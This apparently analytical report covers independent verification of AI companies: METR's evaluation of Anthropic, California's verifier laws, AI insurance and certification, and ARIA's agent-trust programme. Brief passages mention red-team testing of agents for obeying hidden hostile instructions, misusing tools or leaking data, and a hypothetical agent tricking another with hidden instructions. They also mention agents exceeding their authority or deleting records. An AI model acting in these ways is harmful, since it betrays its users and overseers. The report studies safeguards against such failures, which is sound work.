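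The study shows why evaluators need inside access. Including unreleased models raised the estimate from the 1.7 times that Anthropic had reported with its Haiku 5.5 model to 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of test scores. METR also saw informal Slack polls in which employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Without METR, the public might have heard the figure of 12 times without the reasons to discount it.

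But METR also said that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, so the public had to trust METR's judgement more than it would like. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the redactions included METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress. METR had concluded, without much confidence, that it saw no important bottleneck for the next 12 months, but readers can't judge that for themselves without the analysis.

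Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and would have provided "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risk METR was studying. He also said this work was separate from the new embedding programme, so it doesn't show how Anthropic will apply the narrower redaction rules announced in October.

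McCandlish's argument is a fair reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from everyone. Anthropic could show the full report to a second evaluator or a government body, and let them say publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. This would be the closest equivalent to the back-checks in Gujarat, and it would matter to investors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month.

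Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, compared the report's findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against the policy, so Anthropic, rather than METR, would decide whether its evaluator's finding had triggered the policy.

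## Laws that license or require independent verifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators and negotiated the terms, and either company could have refused outside evaluation. Legislators can change this by setting who is qualified to check AI companies or by requiring the companies to be checked. California enacted two laws of the first kind in September 2026, and experts advising its governor have since recommended requiring checks.

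### A market of licensed verifiers

The best-known model leaves the goals to government and the checking to private organisations. Scholl, who opposes it, describes it roughly as follows:

1. The government decides what outcomes AI developers must achieve. It might require, for example, that a public chatbot give no serious help to an untrained person trying to make a virus.
2. It licenses private verifiers, known as independent verification organisations (IVOs), to certify developers against those standards.
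3. A developer that joins the scheme must get a certificate from one of the licensed verifiers. In return, it gets partial protection from certain lawsuits.
4. If a verifier fails to ensure those outcomes, the government can take away its licence.

These laws are attractive because officials don't need to know how to test a model. They decide which harms are unacceptable, and verifiers compete to find better ways of detecting them.

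Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described such "regulatory markets" in 2023. In their version, governments would require companies to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator. Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, would make joining voluntary and attract developers with protection from lawsuits.

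The two versions also differ on penalties. Hadfield and Clark's private regulator could punish a developer without expelling it. Scholl notes that Fathom's proposal lacks this option. Suppose a developer pays its verifier $2 million a year and skips a test it had promised to run. A regulator that could fine the developer $500,000 might do so and keep the client. A verifier that could only withdraw the certificate would lose $2 million a year by doing so, and would probably overlook a small breach.

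### California's two laws

Fathom was the source of California's SB 813, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Fathom's *The Missing Layer* states that philanthropists fund the organisation and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers.

An early draft followed the licensing model closely. The state's attorney general would have designated verifiers for three years at a time, according to the official summaries collected in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). If someone sued a certified developer over injury or property damage, the court would have presumed the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. A later draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, replaced this with a state commission on AI standards and with assessments against an "advanced safety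 standard". Legislators dropped all these features before the bill passed.

The law as enacted, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much more modest. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating an AI auditor as an IVO. Applicants can be individuals, companies, universities or nonprofits. They must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems and must tell the agency which tests and measures they propose to use.

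Under this law, an independent verifier can charge market rates to the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor the amount depends on the result. It must also be free of the company's control and not depend on the company to operate. These rules prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but a verifier may still fear losing next year's contract if its report is harsh.

The agency will also have to decide how to treat in-kind help from AI companies. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI paid for. An investigator who can't afford to read the evidence without the company's help depends on that company in an important way.

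SB 813 also leaves out much of the first and last steps of the licensing model. It sets no outcomes for developers to achieve. The agency can suspend a verifier for misconduct or carelessness, such as false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records or weak cybersecurity. The grounds for suspension don't include harm caused by a system the verifier approved, though a bad enough mistake might count as evidence of incompetence. A verifier that carefully followed a weak standard would probably keep its designation.

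No developer has to hire an IVO, and one that does gets only a small legal benefit. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Suppose a hospital sues because an AI agent deleted its patient records. The developer can cite its audit as evidence of care, but the law doesn't presume from the audit that the developer was careful. The hospital could presumably use any faults the audit found against the developer, so a cautious lawyer might advise against a thorough audit.

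The second law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors. The enacted text, available in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with California law.

| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify verifiers with proven expertise in AI risk | Register everyone who audits AI for compliance with state law |
| Deadline in the law | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Registry by 1 January 2029 |
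| Must auditors take part? | No | Yes, for these audits, from 1 January 2029 |
| Competence | The agency judges applicants against its criteria | Auditors describe their own standards and methods, and must assign competent staff |
| Sanction | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry, after a chance to fix or contest the problem |

AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence. Auditors can't review their own work or audit a company if another business interest would be likely to bias them. An individual can't negotiate for a job with the company during the audit, or examine work they were responsible for there in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have kept auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them apply as soon as the audit ends. Licensed accountants are exempt from most of these rules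 if they follow their own profession's rules.

The auditor's report must disclose what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. These disclosures would help a buyer tell a thorough audit from a superficial one, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the company. A school choosing an AI tutor could look up the auditor in the registry but would not learn what the auditor had found.

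The state agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). If fees from 50 registered auditors had to cover that cost, each would owe $100,000 to $200,000 a year, which would drive away many small nonprofits and university groups.

Both laws may matter most as preparation for later requirements. Justine Gluck, an AI policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that they were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

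### What the governor's experts recommended

Governor Gavin Newsom soon moved the deadlines forward. His executive order told the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027 and finish the main work on the registry by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). It also set up the expert group that would advise on stronger laws. Among other questions, the group would consider whether the largest developers should have to host a verifier on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

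Newsom released the four experts' recommendations on 18 November. Hadfield was one of them, and their advice would restore much of what SB 813 had left out. Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they want the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that lost its independence or expertise. The experts also suggest that the state consider assigning evaluations itself instead of letting companies hire their auditors.

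Having the state assign auditors to AI companies would address a problem that evaluators admit. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. Random assignment was also one of the four changes in the Gujarat experiment. The experts recommend only that California consider assignment.

A surcharge on auditors' fees to pay for a public computing centre seems less wise. If the state fixed the scope of each audit, the surcharge would only make the audit more expensive. If companies could decide how much auditing to buy, the surcharge would give them a reason to buy less. A levy on developers could raise the same money without discouraging audits.

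The experts would also let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model when its developer refuses to act, which would give a verifier's warning more force than a published report. Companies would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, which could help verifiers find their own mistakes.

The recommendations cover only catastrophic risks, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses. A diagnostic model that regularly missed tumours might never meet that definition. The recommendations still need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised quick action on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention licensed verifiers in the statement quoted by CalMatters.

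### Requirements in Illinois and the EU

Illinois has gone further than California by requiring annual audits of large developers from 2028, under SB 315, so a company with something to hide can't decline one. An early version of the bill that became SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, required independent audits from 2030. Its supporters dropped the requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

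People who want more auditing disagree about how much a legal requirement helps. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong requirements can stop companies from testing just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that organisations tend to do the minimum when they do an assessment only to satisfy the law. Both effects are plausible. A requirement would probably improve conduct most at companies that would otherwise have no audit, and it could make more willing companies less open with their auditors.

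Federal law may override the states' choices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal for Congress to adopt elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then bar states from making their own rules. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would become the government's main evaluator. The proposal could extend Illinois's audits to the whole country or end them, depending on which elements Congress adopted.

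The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable ones, and to attack them as an adversary would, but it doesn't require them to hire an outsider. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice from 2025 agree to also have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody suitable. The second exception could be important while so few evaluators exist.

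The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it needs more information to judge compliance or wants to investigate a systemic risk. In those cases a public authority chooses the evaluator, an arrangement California's experts want their state to consider.

### Whether verification can keep politics out

Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that verifiers working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. Scholl calls this fanciful, pointing out that vaccines are safe but the facts haven't protected them from politics.

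The vaccine example shows that people can reject good evidence, but the evidence is still useful to a doctor who wants to know whether a vaccine works. A more serious problem with Freedman's proposal is that testing an AI system also involves political choices. Suppose a verifier reports that a chatbot gave three of 50 biology students serious help with a dangerous experiment. Politicians can decide whether three is too many, but the verifier has already chosen to test students instead of experienced biologists, given them a week instead of a month, and decided what counts as serious help. With other choices, the result might have been 20 out of 50.

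SB 813 invites verifiers to propose their own measures, so private organisations could make many of these choices without voters noticing. The state could instead specify the tests in detail, which would separate facts from politics more cleanly. But verifiers would then lose much of their freedom to invent better tests, and that freedom was a main reason for using private verifiers.

### Whether competition makes verifiers lenient

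Scholl also objects that verifiers would compete for developers by being fast and cheap, and so would do only the minimum the government requires. He argues that licensing doesn't prevent this, because the rating agencies were also certified by the government and still faced few consequences for inaccurate ratings. Customers may not insist on strict checks either. People buying a building want strong fire rules because they don't want it to burn down, but some AI buyers may prefer a lightly checked product with more features, since other people would bear part of the risk.

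The strength of this argument depends on how likely the state is to catch a lenient verifier. Suppose leniency brings in an extra $2 million a year, and losing the licence would cost the verifier $20 million. Leniency pays if the yearly chance of losing the licence is below 10%. If officials wait for a disaster to reveal the problem, the chance might be 2%, and the expected loss only $400,000 a year. If they repeat a random sample of every verifier's tests, the chance might be 25%, and the expected loss $5 million a year.

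Competition alone doesn't make verifiers lenient. Certificate authorities compete for the websites they check, but browser makers can detect some of their mistakes and drop them. Scholl still has the stronger argument for now, because SB 813 doesn't require the agency to repeat any of a verifier's work, and only narrow tests of AI are easy to repeat. Officials will also hesitate to remove a verifier if only a few organisations can test frontier models.

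Comparing several evaluators' results would make a lenient report stand out, unless all the evaluators were equally eager to be invited back. Jefferson Public Radio reported that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 urging companies to admit several groups, each with as much access as the company's own safety staff.

### Inspection by the state

The state could avoid the competition problem by inspecting AI companies itself. A public inspector has no client to lose, and a law could give inspectors the power to demand evidence and stop a release. Inspectors could also compare companies, whereas a private verifier might see only one.

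The US government's conduct in 2026 shows some of the drawbacks. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that an officially voluntary testing programme had become compulsory licensing. The administration withdrew public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies, apparently at the government's request. Nobody had published the conditions a model had to meet, and the essay's author, a former White House staffer, thinks officials didn't know them either. Nobody the author knew in the administration had experience with frontier AI. Senior officials had hired a CAISI director who had worked at two AI companies, then fired him within days, and the rest of CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of that period under a stop-work order. The essay's disclaimer that it doesn't represent OpenAI's views suggests a connection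 to a company that benefits from quick releases, but anyone who wanted consistent decisions would worry about an inspector without a published standard.

These are mostly failures of one administration, and a better-staffed agency with published rules could avoid them. But a government would have to compete with AI companies for the same experts. Albergotti (2026) warns in *US needs nimble approach to technological governance* that laws like California's become outdated almost immediately and that oversight of AI may be impossible or too expensive. SB 813 is less likely to become outdated because it leaves the tests to the agency and the verifiers, who can update them.

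A state with few experts could get more from them by having them check the work of private verifiers. If private verifiers did 100 evaluations a year, a public team might repeat ten chosen at random. The team would need far fewer people than if it did all 100, and no verifier would know in advance which of its results the team would check.

### Making a verdict count in another country

A Finnish hospital that wants to buy a Californian AI model would save money if it could rely on a Californian verifier's report. Other industries make this possible through accreditation and mutual recognition. In **accreditation**, a recognised body examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent to do a particular kind of test. The usual international standard for laboratories is ISO/IEC 17025. Under **mutual recognition**, countries agree to accept results from each other's approved laboratories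 and certifiers, so a company that makes wireless headphones may not have to repeat the same test in each country where it sells them.

Countries are more willing to recognise each other's certificates when the checks are simple. About 30 belong to a recognition arrangement for the Common Criteria, a computer-security scheme with seven levels of examination. Under terms agreed in 2014, members generally must accept each other's certificates only up to the second level, or for products tested against a jointly agreed specification. If AI followed the same pattern, countries might accept a foreign score on a fixed test of a specific model long before they accepted a foreign judgement that a company was safe.

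A country can also accept another's measurement without accepting the conclusion drawn from it. If a Californian verifier found that a model missed 2% of tumours, Finland could trust that figure and still decide that 2% was too many. Finland would also need its own evidence on how well the model reads Finnish medical notes.

If countries widely recognise one another's verifiers, developers could find it easier to shop for a lenient one. If 30 countries each licensed three verifiers and accepted all of one another's, a developer could choose among 90, and the most lenient could vouch for a model in all 30. The web has the same weakness, because any accepted certificate authority can vouch for any site. Countries would therefore need to monitor one another's verifiers and agree how quickly every country must stop accepting one that loses its licence.

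Jefferson Public Radio, citing Finland's foreign ministry, reports that nearly 30 countries have supported a 2026 joint statement calling for independent AI evaluations. The statement doesn't oblige any of them to accept another country's verdicts. They would first need a standard for accrediting verifiers, and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 could supply only part of it. Sharing test methods and incident reports would be a sensible start, and the Atlantic Council argues that countries can begin doing so without waiting for a political agreement.

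Canada's ambassador to the United Nations, David Lametti, suggested that mid-sized countries and California could pool their economic influence to persuade the largest AI companies to follow the statement's safety guidelines. A company might accept one demanding evaluation if passing it gave access to 30 markets. O'Shaughnessy expects that creating an international system will be very hard until the United States has a national one. A bill in Congress, the Frontier Act, would add testing requirements to federal law, but in September one of its supporters was still calling for a committee vote.

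## Certificates and insurance for AI products

Insurers check what they insure even without a law requiring it, because careless checks cost them money. Steam boiler insurance is the best precedent for using that motive to get dangerous technology inspected.

### Boilers and electrical goods

American boilers exploded at a rate of almost one every four days in the 1850s, according to Munich Re, which now owns the country's oldest boiler insurer. Factory owners assumed that their boilers would eventually explode and kill one or two workers.

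Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* traces American boiler insurance to an association that steam users in Manchester formed in 1855, which inspected boilers but paid nothing if one exploded. Another English company added an insurance policy to the inspections in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. By 1916 insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection. In 1915 inspectors found 178,992 defects, of which 22,077 were dangerous.

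The boiler's owner chose and paid the inspector, just as polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors, but the boiler inspector was also the insurer and had to pay for the damage if a boiler it passed exploded. Suppose a worn boiler had a one in 20 chance of exploding within the year and doing $10,000 of insured damage. Passing it would cost the insurer $500 on average, so the insurer would rather fail it and lose the $60 premium. An auditor who bears none of the damage would pass the boiler to keep the client. The owner also couldn't easily find a more lenient insurer, since any other insurer would face the same expected loss.

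This reasoning applies only to losses the insurer has to pay for. In the early days, a plant with two boilers might pay $40 a year for $4,000 of cover on its boilers, machinery and buildings. In 1905, an explosion and fire at Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people and destroyed about $250,000 of property. Policies later came to cover the owner's liability for deaths and injuries, which gave insurers a financial reason to care about the workers too.

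Fire insurers had a similar problem with electrical goods. In 1894 they backed a small testing laboratory in Chicago, which became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested product samples against a standard, let makers put its mark on products that passed, and visited factories to check that later units matched the samples. Manufacturers eventually took over the cost of testing, so this too became an "auditee pays" system. But insurers and building inspectors could still refuse unmarked goods, and insurers would notice if marked ones kept catching fire.

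### A certificate and a policy for AI agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup launched in 2025, wants to do the same for AI agents. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that passing its audit could get agents better insurance terms, as having airbags does for cars. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. The standard has 51 requirements, according to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies get certified.

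Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by the first auditor AIUC authorised, describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's safeguards and helps to close them. It then attacks the agent to see whether it makes things up, leaks data, misuses its tools or obeys hostile instructions hidden in material it reads. Next, an auditor such as Schellman examines the company's policies and records. AIUC issues the certificate and repeats the technical tests at least every quarter, with a full audit once a year.

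ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first customer covered by the linked insurance. AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026) reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, and that businesses can now insure against problems such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. The policy covers financial loss from invented answers and leaked data, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki and so a weak source, also mentions certificates for the software company UiPath and the Fin agent. It lists ElevenLabs as a technical contributor to the standard, so the company may have helped write the test it passed.

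By the rule of three, a perfect score on 5,000 varied tests would still be consistent with up to about 1,800 failures a day if each of the three million agents on ElevenLabs' platform took one call a day. The true number is probably much lower, since ordinary callers are easier to deal with than AIUC's simulated attackers.

Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, criticizes AIUC-1 for not defining "AI agent", which lets the seller decide which agent to submit, with which tools and data. The seller also picks its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that AIUC itself would lose money if certified agents caused losses.

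That reply is stronger the more of the losses AIUC bears. *What if AI goes rogue?* (The Star, 2025) reports that AIUC works with some of the largest insurance companies to provide the policies, so much of the money at risk may be theirs. Suppose certifying a doubtful agent would earn AIUC $200,000 but add $500,000 to expected claims. AIUC would refuse if it bore all the claims, but if it bore a tenth, it would expect to pay $50,000 and come out $150,000 ahead. The other insurers would then have to watch AIUC, much as browser makers watch certificate authorities, and they have enough money at stake to make that worthwhile.

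### A grade without a policy

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, is building a product certificate with no insurance attached. KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm back its AILuminate Global Assurance Program. MLCommons says developers will be able to practise on its tests before taking an official one, and that a "risk label" will sum up the result for non-specialists. It also plans versions for particular languages, regions and industries.

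The underlying benchmark, AILuminate, measures how often a chatbot gives an unacceptable answer to a risky request. Version 1.0, from December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, weapons of mass destruction and unqualified medical or legal advice. The official test uses prompts that developers haven't seen, and other AI models judge the answers. The grade depends mostly on how the chatbot compares with a reference system built from openly available models. The last column is based on an assumed rate of 2% unacceptable answers for the reference system.

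| Grade | Rule | Unacceptable answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times the reference rate | Above 6% |

MLCommons currently grades a chatbot that gets 0.9% of its answers wrong as "very good". If it adopted a safer reference system with a rate of 1%, the same chatbot would be only "good". Relative grades help a buyer choose between products, but they don't show whether any of them is safe enough for a school's 12-year-olds. The school would also need the results for each hazard, since a chatbot could do badly on self-harm and make up for it on other hazards. If a "very good" chatbot hurts somebody, MLCommons pays nothing.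 Its reputation would suffer, but the same risk didn't keep the rating agencies honest.

### Working out a premium

Fitch calculated the price of boiler insurance from the cost of inspections, expected losses, commission and administration. In his formula, the owner paid $2 for each $1,000 of cover, another 10 cents per $1,000 for each boiler, and $25 per boiler for inspection and expenses, plus an adjustment for the district. A plant with four boilers and $50,000 of cover would have paid $120 towards losses and $100 for inspection and expenses, or $220 before the adjustment.

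The same method works for an AI agent if the insurer knows the chance of a claim. Suppose a company's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 million claim. The expected loss is 0.01 × $2 million = $20,000. With a loading of half that amount, the premium is $30,000.

Now suppose the insurer thinks 1% is about right but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

| True chance of a claim | Expected loss | Premium with loading |
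|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| 1% | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| 10% | $200,000 | $300,000 |

The middle price is too low. If the three chances are equally likely, their average is 3.7% and the premium should be $111,000, nearly four times as much. An insurer charging the middle price would lose far more if the highest chance were correct than it would gain if the lowest were.

A careful developer who knows its own chance is 0.1% would be charged 37 times the proper price, and might well go without insurance. If careful developers drop out, the average chance among the rest rises to 5.5% and the premium to $165,000, as in the market for lemons. A test that could tell the three developers apart would let the careful one pay $3,000. The commercial case for a certificate like AIUC-1 is therefore strong if it predicts claims, but only several years of claims can show whether it does.

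Insurers also rely on claims being independent of each other. An insurer with 1,000 such customers, each with a 1% chance of a claim per year, expects ten claims a year and would very rarely see more than 20, which would cost it $40 million. But if all 1,000 agents run on the same model, one flaw could affect every customer at once. If there is a 1% chance of that each year and there are no other claims, the expected loss is still $20 million a year, but a year in which it happens costs the insurer $2 billion.

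### Insurers retreat from AI and sell cover for it

The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that it is covered by general policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. A report by AIUC with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI calls these risks "largely unpriced". PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) reports that some in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help to sell new products.

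Insurers have begun to remove the silent cover. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. The insurer Berkley went further, with an "absolute" exclusion that covers any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity", as National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes it. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from standard liability policies, according to LaPorte (2026), in *Who’s left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*

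Approval doesn't mean an insurer uses the exclusion. AIG told reporters that it adopts Verisk's forms automatically. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), a Verisk executive who helped write the forms said he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called exclusions a "backward step" and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere. In cyber insurance, exclusions that would have affected a victim like Hugging Face were still uncommon in December, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026).

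The exclusions can leave a hospital unsure whether it is covered. National Law Review describes a hypothetical case in which an AI note-taker invents a detail about a patient, who is then misdiagnosed and dies. If a doctor read the note and missed the mistake, the hospital's malpractice insurance should pay. If the note went straight into a prescription order with no person involved, the insurance might not pay.

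Other insurers are selling policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re insures errors by AI models for up to $50 million. Armilla tests a model before covering it, but declines uses involving medical diagnosis or mental health, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). Cowbell plans to sell small American firms a policy from January 2027 that covers AI agents exceeding their authority or leaking data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

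A risk that general insurers exclude may still be measurable. Ordinary commercial property policies exclude boiler explosions, according to NC OSFM, North Carolina's fire marshal's office, but specialists insure them without difficulty. Cyber insurance grew up after general insurers excluded hacking. Refusals by specialists are stronger evidence that a risk is hard to price. Armilla's refusals suggest that it can't yet price the diagnostic model a hospital would most want covered. The head of the insurer Testudo said that the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Past claims are a poor guide to future losses, since AI lawsuits rose 137% between 2024 and 2025, according to a study by the broker Gallagher. Insurers seem able to price modest losses from narrow uses, but are guessing about much of the rest.

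Insurance can also discourage honest reporting of safety problems. David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that if a company's staff report a safety problem under the voluntary White House accord, an insurer might in some cases use the report to deny cover to the company's directors. He meant this to help enforce the accord, but it would also give directors a reason to prefer that staff not put warnings in writing.

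### Certifying benefit as well as safety

An insurer pays for harm and gains nothing from a customer's success. Suppose one diagnostic tool leads to 40 earlier cancer diagnoses and five needless operations a year at a hospital, and another leads to no earlier diagnoses and one needless operation. The second is cheaper to insure, though most patients would prefer the first.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that certificates should require evidence of good outcomes. They compared ten existing instruments, including the EU's AI Act, the main international standard for managing AI and a Swiss consumer label, and found that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A company can therefore satisfy all the rules with a useless product. They argue that people can't sensibly accept a documented risk in return for no benefit. They also argue that companies invest in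 whatever they have to measure, so if certificates only require avoiding harm, companies won't try to achieve more than that.

One proposal is a certificate with tiers, like the green-building label LEED. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that responsible companies already collect. Higher tiers would require stronger evidence of benefit, much as medicine ranks randomised trials above expert opinion. Its proponents admit that buyers may not care about the certificate, and want procurement rules and insurance prices to take it into account.

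Papakonstantinou and colleagues are right about the gap, but benefit is harder to certify than they allow. To show that an AI tutor helps, someone has to compare its pupils with similar pupils who didn't use it. That could take a year, and the company may have replaced the model by then. The result may also not hold in another school. People disagree about what counts as a benefit, since a tutor could raise exam marks but leave children less able to work alone. The paper's proposal to let affected communities define the benefit is fair, but certificates from two communities may then not be comparable. Proving benefit looks practical for a product with one agreed purpose, such as finding tumours, but much less so for a general chatbot.

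### Losses larger than the insurer

Fitch thought it "impossible to gauge" when a boiler catastrophe would happen or what it would cost, and compared the task to predicting an earthquake. Insurers could accept this uncertainty because even the worst explosion was small compared with their resources. AIUC's report puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion, 2,000 times the limit of Munich Re's policy.

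An insurer would struggle to sell cover for a $100 billion loss even if it knew the probability. If the chance were one in 1,000 a year, the expected annual loss would be $100 million, but the insurer would need $100 billion available to pay a claim. If investors wanted an extra 3% a year for putting that much at risk, the premium would have to include another $3 billion, thirty times the expected loss.

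An insurer's incentive to inspect also stops at the policy limit. If it has promised at most $50 million, it loses the same amount whether an accident costs $60 million or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to investigate how far losses could exceed the limit. The AI company's own incentive stops at losses large enough to bankrupt it. Levine (2025) points out in *AI Insurance Is Expensive* that if AI wipes out humanity, there will be nobody left to sue.

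People who want a government backstop can point to nuclear power. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American reactor must buy private insurance, now about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total and leaves Congress to decide what to do about any further costs. Setting this up did not require calculating the exact chance of a meltdown, and each operator has a reason to worry about the others' safety because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

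A similar pool for AI would have far fewer members. Six companies that each promised $10 billion would raise $60 billion, well short of AIUC's estimate. Competitors might also be reluctant to open their systems to one another. The cap is also a subsidy, because the public bears the losses above it and the companies pay no premium for that. The United States could tolerate this with reactors partly because each needs a licence and a federal regulator can shut it down. Without similar powers over AI companies, a government that promised to cover their largest losses would take on the risk that insurers had refused and give the companies less reason to reduce it.

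## Cryptographic trust between AI agents

ARIA, the British research agency, wants to help AI agents hold each other to their agreements. It aims to rule out some kinds of damage in advance, whereas insurance pays out after an agent has done damage. Its Scaling Trust programme has a budget of £49.8 million, according to *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026).

The programme starts from the idea that AI agents could make it much cheaper for strangers to find each other, agree terms and enforce them. ARIA gives the example of a delivery van whose agent pays the residents of a street for the van's fumes, a deal worth only pennies and so too small to justify hiring a lawyer. But an agent can't easily tell whom an unfamiliar agent represents, what that agent will do with private information, or whether it will keep a promise. Today the two would probably go through a platform that sets the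 rules, charges a fee and may see everything they do.

### One loan in four steps

ARIA divides the job of a secure agent into four parts. Suppose Maria wants to borrow £8,000, and the lender's agent asks her agent for her financial records.

1. *Gathering requirements.* Maria tells her agent that she doesn't want the lender to keep her records. The agent has to turn this into exact rules. For example, the lender may see two years of income and repayments but no names of shops, and must delete everything within an hour of its decision. The agent also has to notice what she left out, and ask about it without putting fifty questions to her.
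2. *Negotiating a shared policy.* The lender wants to keep its reasons in case she complains. The two agents agree that it will delete the records but keep her score and a short explanation. The lender's agent might try to talk hers into giving up more, or trick it with hidden instructions, so ARIA wants safeguards against both.
3. *Choosing a security protocol.* The agents pick a technical procedure that will enforce the policy. ARIA describes four levels of skill here, from an assistant that advises a person to a researcher that invents new cryptography. Maria's agent needs only the second level, at which it picks from procedures that experts already know.
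4. *Reporting back.* Maria gets a short statement, which she or her agent can check, that the lender followed the rules.

ARIA expects to concentrate on negotiation and on choosing protocols. The protocols mostly rely on two tools, sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs.

### How attestation works

Maria's agent has to decide whether to send the records before it can know what the lender will do with them. Attestation lets it check which program will receive them. The lender needs a processor with a sealed area, which even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The exchange then goes roughly like this:

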